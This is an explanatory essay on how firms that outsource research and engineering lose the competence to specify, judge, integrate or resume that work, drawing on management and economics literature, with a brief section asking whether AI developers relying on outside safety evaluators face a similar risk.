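# How firms that outsource research lose the competence to use it, and whether AI developers face the same risk

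## What a hollowed-out firm is

A firm is hollowed out when it has lost the internal skills it needs to specify, judge, integrate or resume work that it has handed to others. Such a firm can look healthy from outside because it has customers, a research budget, and contracts with laboratories and engineering consultancies that deliver their reports on time. But its employees can no longer tell whether the research in those reports is good. Managers can check that a contractor kept to the deadline and the price, but not whether it tested the right thing or missed a better approach.

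One way a firm becomes hollowed out is by outsourcing research, which means paying an outside body to do research, design or engineering that the firm could do, or once did, itself. The practice is old. *Balancing Internal and External Knowledge Acquisition* (Grimpe and Kaiser, 2010) notes that the consultancy Arthur D. Little, which sold investigations into improving industrial processes, dates back to 1886. The paper distinguishes outsourcing from offshoring, in which a firm moves research to another place but may still do the work itself. In a typical research contract, the contractor performs a task for a limited time and a fee, and the client receives the results with the rights to exploit them, but even with full rights the client may be unable to do much with the results.

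A firm that buys technical work without becoming hollowed out is an informed buyer, meaning it still knows enough to specify the work and judge the result. Many firms are probably informed buyers of some kinds of work but not others.

### What a firm hands out and what it may lose

A company that sells washing machines can outsource four kinds of work. If it outsources manufacturing, another firm's factory stamps the panels and assembles the machines from the company's drawings. If it outsources detailed design, it gives a supplier only the requirements for a motor (power, size, price), and the supplier's engineers make the drawings. If it outsources development, an outside team turns an idea, such as a machine that uses half the water, into a working model ready for production. If it outsources research, outsiders look for knowledge that nobody has yet, such as how a new kind of detergent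 behaves in very cold water. Using "outsourcing" for all four causes confusion, because a company that has closed its factory and kept its engineers is in a very different position from one that has done the reverse.

A firm that outsources research risks losing four abilities, which do not correspond exactly to the four kinds of work. The first is specifying what it needs precisely enough for a stranger to meet the need, including requirements that seem too obvious to write down. The second is telling good work from bad when it arrives, and preferably earlier, when choosing a contractor. Grimpe and Kaiser list as one hazard of outsourcing that contractors may lack the expertise they claim. A client with no experts of its own is likely to discover this late. The third ability is making the purchased piece work with the rest of the product. The fourth is resuming the work in-house if the supplier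 fails, raises its prices or becomes a competitor.

A firm that loses the ability to bring outsourced work back in-house can still do well for years, because its daily business doesn't require that ability. Losing the ability to judge the work is worse in one respect, because the firm can then no longer tell what else it has lost.

### The knowledge behind those abilities

Cohen and Levinthal's *Absorptive Capacity* (1990) gives the standard account of why a buyer needs knowledge of its own. Absorptive capacity is a firm's ability to recognise useful outside knowledge, understand it and put it to use. They argue that it depends largely on what the firm's people already know about related subjects. In one psychology experiment they cite, students who already knew the programming language Pascal learned LISP much more effectively than students who started with LISP, partly because they already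 understood various programming concepts. Applying this result to companies is an analogy, but they also point to earlier studies in which firms that did their own research made better use of outside information.

If Cohen and Levinthal are right, a research budget pays for discoveries and, as a by-product, keeps the staff able to follow what other people discover. They also express this double role in a formula. A manager who counts only the discoveries will see a cheaper contractor as a pure saving. Cohen and Levinthal add that a firm must already have some absorptive capacity to recognize how valuable that capacity is.

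Cohen and Levinthal also doubt that a firm can simply buy this capacity by hiring staff, engaging consultants or acquiring another company. New technical staff take considerable time to become useful, particularly in product and process development, because so much of what they need to know concerns the firm's own routines, problems and outside relationships. Keeping one well-informed person as a link to the outside world is not enough either, because colleagues need enough background to understand what that person tells them. As an example, they quote a 1977 defence of Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone company AT&T. The company chose not to leave all its research to outside organisations because its researchers had to understand both the technical state of the art and the telephone system's particular problems.

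Much of this background is tacit knowledge, know-how that people learn by practice and cannot fully write down. An experienced welder adjusts to the look of the molten metal and the sound of the arc, while a beginner who exactly follows the manual's settings for current and speed can still make poor joints. Research also involves a good deal of tacit knowledge. Grimpe and Kaiser observe that written results pass easily from contractor to client, while the tacit knowledge tends to stay with the people who did the work. A client without it may then misread the written results.

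Component knowledge is an understanding of how a single part works and how to design it. An engineer with component knowledge of seals can explain why a pump's seal wears out and how a different rubber would change its life and cost. Integrative knowledge is an understanding of how parts affect one another and how to make them work as a whole. For example, a heavier engine may require changes to a car's springs, brakes and steering. Somebody has to foresee those changes, and the engine's supplier has little reason to.

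A firm can buy its components and keep only the integration, but how well this works depends on how strongly the parts interact. For this reason, Henry Chesbrough and David Teece distinguished in 1996 between autonomous innovation (a change to one part that needs no change in the others) and systemic innovation (a change that pays off only if other parts change with it).

### From the "hollow corporation" to the virtual firm

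The economist John Kay, in the Economics Observatory's *The hollow corporation*, traces the idea to Norman Jonas, who wrote in the American magazine Business Week in 1986. The magazine's issue of 3 March that year used "hollow corporation" to criticise manufacturers that made little or nothing themselves and earned their profits from functions such as design and distribution. Fujiwara (1999), in *hollow corporationの多面性* ("The many sides of the hollow corporation"), describes the magazine's examples. General Electric imported $1.4 billion of consumer electronics from Asia in 1985 to sell under its own name. The toy company Lewis Galoob had 115 employees and $58 million in sales. It got most of its ideas from independent inventors and entertainment companies, and it used outside specialists for most of its design work and contractors in Hong Kong for production. Akio Morita, the chairman of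 Sony, said American companies were giving up manufacturing rather than having it taken by Japanese ones. The phrase soon appeared in the Congressional Record. An index to the Record, govinfo's *Business Week (magazine)*, lists "Hollow Corporations" under 4 March, the day after the cover date, and "Hollow Corporation" under 26 March.

Much of the issue dealt with wages, trade and growth, but it already contained the argument about knowledge. A senior vice-president of IBM warned that companies which kept outsourcing would lose their understanding of how to use new technology and eventually their ability to design. IBM had brought out its personal computer quickly by buying many of the parts, then spent hundreds of millions of dollars on automated plants to make important ones itself. The magazine also reported that some experts thought a firm without manufacturing could not design innovative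 products, while others considered this a minor drawback.

Later events did not prove the magazine right. In *Filling in the Hollowed-Out Corporation* (1989), the economist Murray Weidenbaum pointed to falling production costs, better products and a surge in research spending among American manufacturers. He titled his next paper *The Myth of the Hollowed-Out Corporation* (1990). Looking back after thirteen years, Fujiwara found that the forecast of a miserable American economy in the mid-1990s had come true only in places, and that fast, networked companies had by then overwhelmed Japan's large integrated ones. He cautioned that this outcome had other causes too.

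By 1990 the argument had moved from factories to skills. In *The Core Competence of the Corporation*, Prahalad and Hamel (1990) told managers to think of a company as a stock of competences. By this they meant its collective learning, especially about how to coordinate production skills and combine technologies. Much of that learning is integrative knowledge. To make a radio the size of a business card, for example, Casio needed more than a theoretical knowledge of how to put a radio on a chip. It had to combine miniaturisation, microprocessor design, materials science and very thin casings.

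Prahalad and Hamel warned that a firm cannot "rent in" the skills behind its next generation of products, and they cited Chrysler, which bought 252,000 engines from outside in 1985 and 382,000 in 1987. They used "hollowing out" to describe what Korean suppliers were doing to Western customers, whose orders paid for the suppliers' learning. But they praised the Japanese electronics company NEC, which had entered more than 100 alliances by 1987, because its managers went into them intending to absorb the partners' skills. On this view, whether outsourcing hollows out a firm depends largely on whether anyone inside is learning.

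Their article became one of the Harvard Business Review's most requested reprints, according to Coyne, Hall and Clifford in *Is your core competence a mirage*. Other writers used the same idea to argue for more outsourcing. Quinn and Hilmer (1994), in *Strategic Outsourcing*, advised firms to concentrate on core competences and buy in those other activities for which they had neither a critical need nor a special talent, even activities that most people considered integral to a company. Their leading example was Nike, which contracted out all its shoe production, made only some key technical parts itself, and concentrated on research, development and marketing. Although Nike was hollow in Business Week's 1986 sense, it was not hollowed out in the sense that matters here, so long as its own people could still specify and judge a shoe.

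The virtual firm took the idea furthest, keeping a small core and contracting out most of its activities, including development. William Davidow and Michael Malone popularised the term in their book *The Virtual Corporation*. They borrowed it from computing, where "virtual memory" lets a machine work as if it had more memory than it does, as the Korean science-policy bulletin 과학기술정책동향 (1993) explained. Business Week used the term more loosely, for a temporary network of independent companies that share skills, costs and access to markets (quoted in *The Virtual Organization*). The management writer Tom Peters noted in *"How to" Comes to Networking* that in a single week of February 1993, Business Week put virtual corporations on its cover and Fortune promoted "the modular corporation".

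### The case for outsourcing

The enthusiasts had good reasons, the oldest of which is Adam Smith's point that people who specialise produce more. Kay extends it from the workers in a pin factory to whole companies. When he wrote, Apple was worth around $2.75 trillion and held only about $45 billion in property, plant and inventories. Foxconn made its devices, and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC made the processors that Apple designed. A specialist with many customers can keep expensive equipment in use and sees the same problem many times. Its skill also adds to the industrial commons, which is the skills, suppliers and know-how that many firms in an industry use and none owns.

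Quinn and Hilmer thought the greatest gain from outsourcing might be the full use of suppliers' investments, innovations and professional skills, which a firm could duplicate only at prohibitive cost, if at all. For its early Apple II computer, Apple outsourced 70 per cent of its manufacturing costs and components. It outsourced even design and important parts of its marketing, and had its own staff work on the operating system and the software that made the machine distinctive. Quinn and Hilmer also credit outsourcing with shorter development times and lower risk. Their two main examples, Apple and Nike, are successes chosen to illustrate a point, so they show that heavy outsourcing can go well but not how often it does. In 1999, Quinn's *Strategic Outsourcing: Leveraging Knowledge Capabilities* made the bolder claim that outsourcing could cut the time and cost of innovation by 60 to 90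 per cent.

Grimpe and Kaiser give more sober reasons for outsourcing research in particular. A contractor may have know-how and equipment that the client lacks, and several clients can share the cost of one commission. A contractor can also give a project its undivided attention, which helps most when a firm is trying to catch up in a field where it has little competence. Outsiders bring unfamiliar methods, and competition from them can stimulate an in-house laboratory. Grimpe and Kaiser expect cheap labour to matter little, because a firm cannot easily replace skilled researchers with low-paid ones.

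Keeping research in-house does not guarantee competence either. Cohen and Levinthal warn that a group whose members all share the same specialised language and expertise may become closed to outside knowledge. Such a group will reject good ideas because it did not invent them, and a firm that relies on it may judge outside research as poorly as a firm with no researchers.

### The question for AI developers

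Companies that develop advanced AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, employ researchers who study how those models can go wrong and how to prevent it. They also draw on academics and on outside evaluators, which are independent organisations that test a developer's models or review its safety practices. A developer that shrinks its safety team, or disperses the members among other groups, and relies more on outsiders would still need to be an informed buyer. It would need people who can tell an evaluator what to test, recognise a weak result, apply the findings to the next model and resume the research if the outsiders withdrew. It is unclear whether such a developer risks the same loss of competence as firms that outsourced their research and engineering. The comparison may not hold, because the remaining engineers may know enough from related work to do all this, and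 because outside evaluators are there partly to check the developer, unlike a manufacturer's suppliers of motors or engines.

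## How competence decays once the work leaves the firm

A firm loses competence over the several years after it signs its first research contract, in small steps that each make the next more likely. The idea that these steps form a downward spiral owes much to *Outsourcing and industrial decline* (Hamel, Bettis and Bradley, 1992), which management scholars still cite for the claim that outsourcing can hollow out a company. Gould (1997), in *Incompetence and outsourcing*, similarly argued that many firms had gradually destroyed the basis of their competitive advantage by outsourcing one activity after another that had kept them competent.

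### From the first contract to the last in-house project

Suppose a washing-machine company employs twelve engineers to design its motors, then hands motor development to a supplier. Most of the twelve keep their jobs at first, but they now spend their days on schedules, prices and meetings instead of designing motors. Zirpoli and Becker (2017), in *How to avoid innovation competence loss in R&D outsourcing*, point out that a firm that outsources tasks also gives up chances to learn from them. Those chances matter most for tacit knowledge, such as how to combine parts into a car that doesn't vibrate at high speed. Putting the client's and supplier's engineers in the same building may not help, because the client's engineers learn very little if they are busy managing the project and never discuss technical problems in depth with the supplier's.

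People then leave, because an engineer who likes designing motors will want to work where people design them, which may well be at the supplier. The company has little reason to replace her, and a new graduate would have no project to learn on anyway. *On the Determinants of Organizational Forgetting* (David and Brachet, 2011) examined ambulance crews' calls to injured people in Mississippi between 1991 and 2005. Because the data linked each result to an individual paramedic, the study could separate the skill that paramedics lost while still employed from the experience that companies lost when newcomers replaced veterans. Turnover did twice as much damage as individual skill decay, even though the ambulance companies replaced the people who left. David and Brachet add that poor records of past experience make both losses worse, since veterans have little to refresh their memories with and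 newcomers have little to read.

Once the experts have left, specifications become vague. Someone who has designed washing machine motors knows that a wet duvet can unbalance the drum, so she specifies how the motor must behave when that happens. Her successor, who has only bought motors, specifies the power, size and price. The supplier meets the specification, but the machine shakes, and the two firms argue about who should pay for the redesign. Zirpoli and Becker report that the Italian carmaker Fiat had this kind of trouble.

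Vague specifications also make it harder to choose between bids, because the company has no clear standard to judge them by. A supplier that hasn't understood the difficult part of the job may well submit the lowest bid. Grimpe and Kaiser note that clients often have considerable trouble steering and checking contract research, and that choosing, monitoring and assessing contractors takes up scarce management attention. A manager who can't assess the technical content will probably rely on price, reputation and punctuality. When the results arrive, the company may also accept tests that the supplier chose.

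Meanwhile the supplier gets the practice that the client gave up, and it may use what it learns to serve the client's competitors. Gould observes that firms try to keep sensitive market information from their suppliers, but that the outsourced component or service itself embodies such information. A supplier that receives an order for 300,000 unusually quiet motors, for instance, can infer a good deal about the washing machines its client plans to sell next year. The supplier's bargaining position also improves. In the early years the client could threaten to take the work back, which limited the price. Once both sides know that the client can't do this, the supplier can raise its price until switching suppliers or rebuilding the team would be cheaper.

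When somebody eventually proposes designing the next motor in-house, the estimate is too high because the company would have to hire people, wait while they learned, and replace old test equipment. Cost accounting also makes the projects that stay in-house look more expensive. If a test laboratory costs £1 million a year and ten projects share it, each bears £100,000. If eight of the ten go to suppliers, the remaining two bear £500,000 each, although nobody working on them has become less efficient. In what accountants call a death spiral, the company then outsources those two as well and closes the laboratory.

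The comparison that leads to this last decision may be correct, because by then the supplier is cheaper and better. That makes the spiral hard to stop from inside the firm. Zirpoli and Becker describe firms that recognise their learning problem but no longer have the time or resources to bring design and engineering back.

None of these steps is inevitable. A company that still designs one in five of its own motors keeps some people in practice and has somewhere to train new ones. The evidence for the steps is uneven. David and Brachet measured the effect of turnover, but the account of vague specifications and redesign comes from case studies of firms that got into trouble.

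### Why the saving shows up before the loss

Suppose the twelve motor engineers cost £1.8 million a year and the supplier charges £1.2 million for the same work. If the company no longer pays the engineers, the first year's accounts show a saving of £600,000 but not the loss of skill. Accounting rules generally treat research spending as a cost in the year it occurs, and they don't let a company list what its employees know as an asset, so there is nothing on the balance sheet to write down when that knowledge is lost.

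The costs appear later and under other headings, such as a redesign, a late launch, warranty claims or a higher price when the contract is renewed. Managers may see each as bad luck. To trace the costs to the outsourcing decision, someone would have to estimate how good a motor the old team would have designed, and the people best able to do that have left.

Zirpoli and Becker describe outsourcing as a trade-off over time. The firm immediately gets lower costs and access to specialists, but faces a growing risk that outsourcing will weaken its problem-solving and absorptive capacity and eventually raise its total research and development costs. This trade-off can make sense for a company that plans to stop selling washing machines in three years and can let its expertise in motors decline. A little outsourcing also seems to do more good than harm. In a survey of German firms, Grimpe and Kaiser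 found that performance fell only when outsourcing exceeded a certain level.

### Cohen and Levinthal's formula

The formula in which Cohen and Levinthal expressed the double role of in-house research comes from an earlier paper, *Innovation and Learning* (1989). It adds what a firm learns from its competitors and from university and government laboratories to what the firm discovers itself:

z = M + γ(θΣMj + T)

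The symbols have the following meanings:

- z is the amount that a firm adds to its stock of technical and scientific knowledge in a given period.
- M is the firm's own research in that period.
- Mj is the research of another firm, j, in the same industry, and ΣMj is the total for all the other firms.
- θ is the share of that research which leaks out and becomes available to others. It runs from 0 (everything stays secret) to 1 (everything gets out).
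- T is useful knowledge from outside the industry, for example from universities.
- γ is the firm's absorptive capacity, here the share of all this available knowledge that it can actually take in and use. It also runs from 0 to 1.

The crucial assumption is that γ rises with M, the firm's own research, and is lower when the outside knowledge is harder to learn. People who run their own experiments are much better prepared to use outside research than people who only read reports. They know which published results are surprising and which methods tend to fail. They can often see that a finding about one material will probably apply to another, and they have the equipment to check.

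As a hypothetical example, suppose a firm does 20 units of research itself. Its competitors do 120 units, half of which leaks out (θ = 0.5), and universities contribute another 40, so the pool of outside knowledge is 60 + 40 = 100. If the firm can use half of that pool (γ = 0.5), it gains 20 + 50 = 70 units of knowledge in the period. Now suppose it cuts its own research to 5 units. A manager who treats γ as fixed expects the firm to gain 5 + 50 = 55, a loss of 15 that matches the cut. But if γ falls to 0.25, the firm gains only 5 + 25 = 30, which is 40 less than before the cut.

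The marginal value of in-house research is 1 + γ′(M)(θΣMj + T), where γ′(M) is the increase in absorptive capacity from one more unit. The 1 is the direct discovery, and the rest is the improved use of other people's work, which grows with the outside pool, θΣMj + T. So when more good research becomes available elsewhere, a firm may have more reason to do its own, though a manager looking for savings would expect the opposite. In *Innovation and Learning*, Cohen and Levinthal showed that leaks within an industry may encourage research, whereas economists had traditionally argued that leaks discourage it because each firm can wait for the others to pay for it. Aghion and Jaravel also develop the point that different firms' research can be complementary in *Knowledge Spillovers, Innovation and Growth*.

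Leahy and Neary (2007), in *Absorptive capacity, R&D spillovers, and public policy*, criticise two of the equation's assumptions. The first is that the share of outside research a firm can absorb depends on its own research but not on how much outside research there is. A laboratory of five people that can use a quarter of 100 reports could then also use a quarter of 10,000. The second is that harder outside knowledge always makes in-house research more valuable for learning. This is plausible when the knowledge is fairly easy to begin with, but once it is almost impossible to absorb, more in-house work hardly helps. In their more general model, in-house research does not help a firm learn from others if anyone can absorb the outside knowledge without effort or if nobody can absorb it at all.

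Leahy and Neary nevertheless consider the evidence for absorptive capacity strong. The work they cite includes a study of industries across thirteen OECD countries and a case study of pharmaceutical companies.

The model also covers a slightly different problem, in which a firm picks up knowledge from competitors and universities. A contractor hands over a report, explains it and is usually willing to answer questions, so a client can probably use a larger share of research it has commissioned than of research that leaks from a competitor. But the client needs people who can follow the explanation and think of the right questions, so the share should still depend on what its staff know.

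### An illustrative stock of skill

In the equation, absorptive capacity depends on the current period's research. In practice it builds up over many years, as Cohen and Levinthal stressed in their 1990 paper. A firm that invests too little early on in a fast-moving field may later fail to see the value of new developments there, and so never invest enough to catch up.

A simple calculation shows how slowly such a stock drains and refills. All its numbers are illustrative. Suppose a firm has a skill stock of 100, which loses 20 per cent of its value each year as people forget, leave or fall behind. In-house work adds to the stock, so that

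next year's stock = 0.8 × this year's stock + in-house work.

The stock stays at 100 when the firm does 20 units of in-house work a year, because this work replaces the loss. The firm then cuts this work to 5 units a year for five years, and then restores it to 20. Each year, 100 units of outside research are available. The last column assumes the firm can use half of these when its stock is 100, and proportionally less when its stock is lower.

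| Year | In-house work that year | Skill stock at year's end | Outside research it can use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 100 | 50 |
| 1 | 5 | 85 | 42.5 |
| 3 | 5 | 63.4 | 31.7 |
| 5 | 5 | 49.6 | 24.8 |
| 6 | 20 | 59.7 | 29.8 |
| 8 | 20 | 74.2 | 37.1 |
| 10 | 20 | 83.5 | 41.7 |

A year after cutting its in-house work by three-quarters, the firm still has 85 per cent of its skill. Managers reviewing the outsourcing at that point would probably call it a success. After five years the firm has about half its original skill and can use only a quarter of the outside research, down from half. If it never restored the in-house work, its skill would settle at 25 per cent of the original level.

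When a firm restores the work, the skill returns more slowly. Five years after the firm returns to its old level of effort, the stock is only about 83.5, and it takes more than ten years to pass 95. To get back to 100 within five years, the firm would have to do about 25 units of work a year, a quarter more than before the cut. This assumes that the firm can find people to do the work and still has somebody to train them.

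Over the ten years, the firm saves 75 units of in-house work and loses the use of about 154 units of outside research. About 68 of those units are lost after the firm returns to its old level of effort. Putting the savings into more outside research wouldn't make up for the loss. Even if the contractor were twice as productive as the firm's own staff, so that the 15 units saved each year yielded another 30 units of research, the firm could use only about 32 of the resulting 130 units in year five.

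These results depend on the assumed link between skill and use. With diminishing returns to skill, the firm would lose less at first. If the usable share were S/(S + 100), where S is the skill stock, the firm could still use 33 units in year five rather than 25. The results depend even more on the assumed 20 per cent annual loss of skill. If the loss were 5 per cent, and the firm had been doing just enough in-house work to hold the stock at 100, cutting that work by the same three quarters would leave the stock at about 83 after five years.

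### How fast organisations forget

Economists have tried to measure this rate, mostly in factories. They start from the learning curve, the regular fall in the labour needed per unit as a plant produces more. If a plant never forgot, a unit it built ten years ago would count as much towards its experience as one it built last month. To allow for forgetting, researchers shrink past experience by a fixed percentage each period before adding the new output, and choose the percentage that best fits the data. David and Brachet set out this model, which has the same form as the skill-stock calculation above.

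The best-known data come from Liberty ships, the standard cargo vessels that American yards built in large numbers during the Second World War. In 1990, Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple concluded that the yards' knowledge decayed by about 15 to 25 per cent a month, according to César Hidalgo, a researcher on how knowledge grows and spreads, who is quoted in kingcnut's *The Organisational Forgetting Curve*. At that rate, a yard that stopped building ships would have between 3 and 14 per cent of its knowledge left after a year.

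Later work lowered the figure considerably. For *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, Thompson (2007) assembled better data from primary sources in the US National Archives to control for changes in what the yards were building. A yard that switches to an unfamiliar type of ship needs more labour for a while, and in cruder data the increase looks like forgetting. Hidalgo puts Thompson's estimate at 3 to 6 per cent a month, a rate at which a yard would lose half its knowledge in one to two years. But in his own summary, Thompson describes the rate as much smaller than earlier estimates and writes that it "may well be zero".

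Lanier Benkard's *Learning and Forgetting* (2000) examined the L-1011 TriStar, a wide-body airliner that Lockheed built from the early 1970s to the early 1980s. Lockheed cut production sharply in the later 1970s, and the labour needed for each aircraft rose instead of continuing to fall, as it would on an ordinary learning curve. Benkard estimated that the company's production experience lost about 4 per cent of its value a month, which leaves roughly 61 per cent after a year. Experience with one version of the aircraft also carried over only partly to the next.

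The 20 per cent a year in the illustrative calculation is a little under 2 per cent a month. That is slower than Benkard's estimate and the range Hidalgo gives for Thompson, but too fast if Thompson's lowest reading is right. It seems reasonable to conclude that some organisations forget quickly, and that the most alarming early figure was probably too high.

### How far factory data apply to research

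The rates from the factory studies probably don't carry over to research. Those studies mostly recorded how much labour a product took, which is a measure of speed, and David and Brachet note that people lose speed more readily than accuracy. A buyer of research needs something closer to accuracy, because it has to judge whether an experiment tested the right thing.

How much people forget also depends on the kind of task. Most studies of organisational forgetting look at work that follows a fixed sequence of steps, where individual skill fades most. Charles Bailey's 1989 laboratory study, *Forgetting and the Learning Curve*, reviews psychological research showing that people may forget almost nothing of a continuous skill such as riding a bicycle, but a good deal of a procedure such as operating a computer. Scientific research involves some of both. A scientist who spends three years managing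 contracts may forget how to run a particular instrument but still recognise a badly designed experiment. On this evidence, an individual researcher's judgement may last longer than a shipyard's efficiency did.

Other differences make research more vulnerable. A Liberty ship of 1944 was much like one of 1942, so a welder who forgot nothing was still fully competent. In a fast-moving science, researchers who stop working will be out of date within a few years, however good their memory. Research groups are also small. A yard with thousands of workers can lose fifty without much trouble, but a group of six that loses its two best people may be unable to judge work in its own field. David and Brachet's finding about turnover suggests that such departures may matter more than forgetting. However, they chose to study paramedics, whose dispatchers send the nearest free crew and so can't match the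 most experienced person to the hardest case, as a research manager can.

Finally, Lockheed's experience faded because the company was building fewer aircraft, but a firm that outsources research may still do plenty of technical work. Its staff may review the supplier's designs in detail, repeat some of the tests or work on closely related problems. How much competence the firm keeps will depend on how much of this work its staff still do and how closely that work resembles the research it outsourced.

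## Which research and engineering a firm can safely hand out

A washing-machine company that buys its door hinges from a supplier will probably lose some knowledge of hinges and little else. If it also buys the software that sets the spin speed for each load, it may lose much of its understanding of how the motor, springs and drum work together. Management scholars have proposed several rules for telling such cases apart, most of which depend on how strongly the outsourced work interacts with the rest of the product and how much the buyer still knows about that work.

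### Autonomous and systemic changes

The best-known rule comes from Chesbrough and Teece's *Organizing for Innovation*, first published in the Harvard Business Review in 1996, when virtual firms were in fashion. They accepted that some outsourcing can make a company more creative and that virtual firms make sense under certain conditions, but argued that going virtual often does innovation more harm than good, mainly because of conflicts of interest. A supplier that profits from the present arrangement will resist a change that upsets it, and a virtual firm can only bargain with that supplier because it lacks the authority that the head of a single corporation has to overrule a department.

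This conflict hardly arises with an autonomous innovation. The maker of a washing machine's pump can develop a quieter bearing on its own, without changing anyone else's parts. A heat pump that recovers heat from the waste water is a systemic innovation, because the cabinet, plumbing, wiring and software all have to change with it. The supplier of the ordinary heater would lose its business, and the other suppliers would have to pay for redesigns before anyone knew whether the machine would sell.

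The choice also depends on whether anyone outside the firm already has the necessary skill. Buying an autonomous change is usually safe when several suppliers can make it, because the firm can compare their offers and switch. If nobody can make it yet, the firm has to develop the skill itself or share the cost with a partner. An alliance may suit a systemic change that outsiders can already make, provided the firm watches its partners, who will tend to steer the design towards their own products. The case for working in-house is strongest when a change is systemic and nobody has the skill, because the people designing each part must then find out from one another what the new product requires.

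Economists have mostly tested a cruder question, whether firms bring work in-house when the technology is uncertain, and their results conflict. Wolter and Veloso review the evidence in *The Effects of Innovation on Vertical Structure* (2008). A study of the car industry found that uncertainty led companies to buy components where there were many suppliers, while a study of notebook computers found the reverse for innovative displays. Research on the information services of large American companies found no relationship.

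Wolter and Veloso attribute part of the confusion to researchers not saying what kind of innovation they were studying. They classify changes by whether they are autonomous or systemic, and by whether they build on a firm's know-how or make it obsolete. An electronic timer may fit into the same space in a washing machine as a mechanical one, but a company with a superb team for mechanical timers would gain little by keeping that team.

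Independent companies have also managed systemic innovations. A digital video disc is useless without a player that can read it, so the makers of both had to agree on a standard. *Systemic Innovation and the Virtues of Going Virtual* describes how two alliances, one led by Toshiba and the other by Philips and Sony, backed competing designs for the DVD before settling on a compromise. These companies had their own research laboratories, so while the DVD is good evidence that an alliance can do the job of a single corporation, it does not show that an alliance can succeed without competent members.

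### The IBM PC

The IBM PC is the usual example used to warn firms against buying in the important parts of a product, and Chesbrough and Teece used it too. Fine and Whitney (1996), in *Is the Make-Buy Decision Process a Core Competence?*, describe how the large computer companies of the 1970s made nearly everything in their machines themselves, from processors to application software. To compete with the Apple II, IBM instead chose a modular design, bought the microprocessor from Intel and the operating system from Microsoft, and released the PC in August 1981.

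Dedrick and Kraemer (2008), in *Globalization of Innovation*, consider the IBM PC's design the key influence on the industry's structure, a global network of independent suppliers. Other companies could buy the same Intel processor and Microsoft operating system and assemble compatible machines, so IBM became one seller among many. Intel and Microsoft came to dominate their own markets. Intel then began to make motherboards and added functions to its chips that software companies had previously sold, while Microsoft moved into application software and network services.

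In *Design Rules, Volume 2*, Carliss Baldwin calls a component a strategic bottleneck if it is essential to some part of a system, unique, and controlled by a profit-seeking company. By this definition, IBM bought both of the PC's main strategic bottlenecks from other companies.

It is less clear that IBM was hollowed out. The company still developed processors and operating systems for its larger computers, so its engineers could presumably judge what Intel and Microsoft delivered. IBM lost control of the product and much of the profit, but that can happen even to a fully informed buyer. A manager applying the rule about autonomous changes and capable suppliers in 1980 might well have made the same choice, because the suppliers existed and their parts could plug into a modular design. The danger was that customers would come to insist on those suppliers' parts.

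### Modular products and their limits

Advocates of modularity draw a more optimistic lesson from computers. In a modular product, the strong interactions occur within components, which connect to one another only through fixed interfaces. *Beyond Product Architecture* (Becker and Zirpoli, 2011) traces the dominant version of this view to Baldwin and Kim Clark's *Design Rules* (2000). A company first sets design rules, which cover the architecture, the interfaces, how the components fit together and the tests they must pass. A supplier that follows the rules can then design the inside of its component as it likes. A home stereo owner, for example, can connect one firm's speakers to another firm's CD player and amplifier, even though their designers may never have met. On this view, the company that sets the rules can specialise in integrative knowledge and leave component knowledge to its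 suppliers.

Some firms have done very well this way. Sun Microsystems, founded in 1982, built very fast workstations from off-the-shelf hardware and software, outsourced much of its manufacturing, and largely drove its less modular rival Apollo Computer out of the market. But fixed interfaces also help competitors. Other companies made storage and other devices that connected to IBM's System/360 mainframes without IBM's permission, using connection points IBM had designed for its own equipment.

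Sturgeon (1997), in *Does Manufacturing Still Matter?*, found that American electronics firms were outsourcing on a large scale. In April 1996, Apple announced the sale of its largest American computer factory, in Fountain, Colorado, to the contract manufacturer SCI Systems, even though Apple was struggling to make enough computers to meet demand. SCI agreed to keep making Apple's products there for three years, and most of the 1,100 workers were to stay. SCI could also use the production lines for its other customers, more than fifty firms including Hewlett-Packard and IBM.

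Sturgeon observed that firms generally outsourced production but kept product definition, design and marketing. He noted that this made them more dependent on the quality of their designs, since a competitor could hire the same factories. His evidence supports outsourcing manufacturing across a well-specified boundary, but it gives little reason to think the same firms could have outsourced design.

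The main objection to modularity is that many products are less modular than their makers assume. Becker and Zirpoli point out that some parts of a complex product often still interact however engineers divide it. In a car crash, for example, the right moment for the airbag to inflate depends on how the front of the car crumples and how far the seat belt stretches. Separate suppliers can make the airbag and the belt, but someone has to understand both well enough to adjust them to each other and to the body.

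New technology can also change which parts affect each other, so a division of work that suited the last model may not suit the next. Becker and Zirpoli cite research on the Japanese car industry that found a carmaker's knowledge of individual components matters most when the technology is new. A carmaker that has left all component knowledge to its suppliers may not notice that its design rules are out of date. Fiat had this kind of problem when it relied on modular design to outsource much of its engineering.

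Checking whether a product is really modular is hard. Engineers could list every task and decision in the design and trace which ones depend on which, but often only the people directly involved know about a dependency, and they may not realise that they know it. Interviewing them all is expensive, so most companies wait until the dependencies cause faults and delays. A company that has outsourced the work will find checking even harder, because some of the people it needs to interview work for somebody else.

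### Why firms know more than they make

If components interact in ways that nobody can fully predict, a firm needs to understand parts that it doesn't make. Brusoni, Prencipe and Pavitt reached this conclusion in *Knowledge Specialization, Organizational Coupling, and the Boundaries of the Firm* (2001) from the history of aircraft engine control systems. These systems regulate fuel flow and adjust the engine to the pilot's commands and the flying conditions. Engine makers buy many of the components from specialists.

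Brusoni and colleagues give two reasons why the engine makers still need to know more than their own production requires. First, the technologies in an engine develop at different speeds. Digital electronics, for instance, has advanced much faster than the metal parts of a compressor. A faster controller might let the engine run safely closer to the compressor's limits, but only someone who understands both is likely to see the opportunity and the danger. Second, changing one component has unpredictable effects on the rest of the engine. A firm with this broader knowledge can coordinate a loose network of suppliers and still put the whole product together.

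Prencipe (2000) found that engine makers deepened their knowledge of component technologies as well as keeping it broad. He argued that they had to understand the inner workings of bought-in components to specify, assess, test and integrate them. These are largely the abilities that a hollowed-out firm has lost. Brusoni and Prencipe (2001), in *Managing Knowledge in Loosely Coupled Networks*, criticise other writers for assuming that a decision to make or buy a component settles what the firm should know about it. A firm can close its production line for fuel valves and still employ people who test valves, build experimental ones and follow the research.

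In *Exploring the Miracle*, Acha, Brusoni and Prencipe used patents to trace firms' knowledge of aircraft structures, systems and instruments, and concluded that the firms that integrate aircraft need the broadest knowledge. Turkina, Van Assche and Mudambi (2025) argued that the engine industry's technology has become more complex and interdependent, and that the firms coordinating its supply chains need to cover a wider range of technologies than other firms.

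This is fairly strong evidence of how aircraft and engine makers work, but weaker evidence of what other firms need. Patents can show that integrators have broad knowledge, but not how badly they would perform without it. Aircraft engines are also unusual because they combine many technologies and a failure can be fatal, so a maker of garden furniture can probably get by with much less surplus knowledge.

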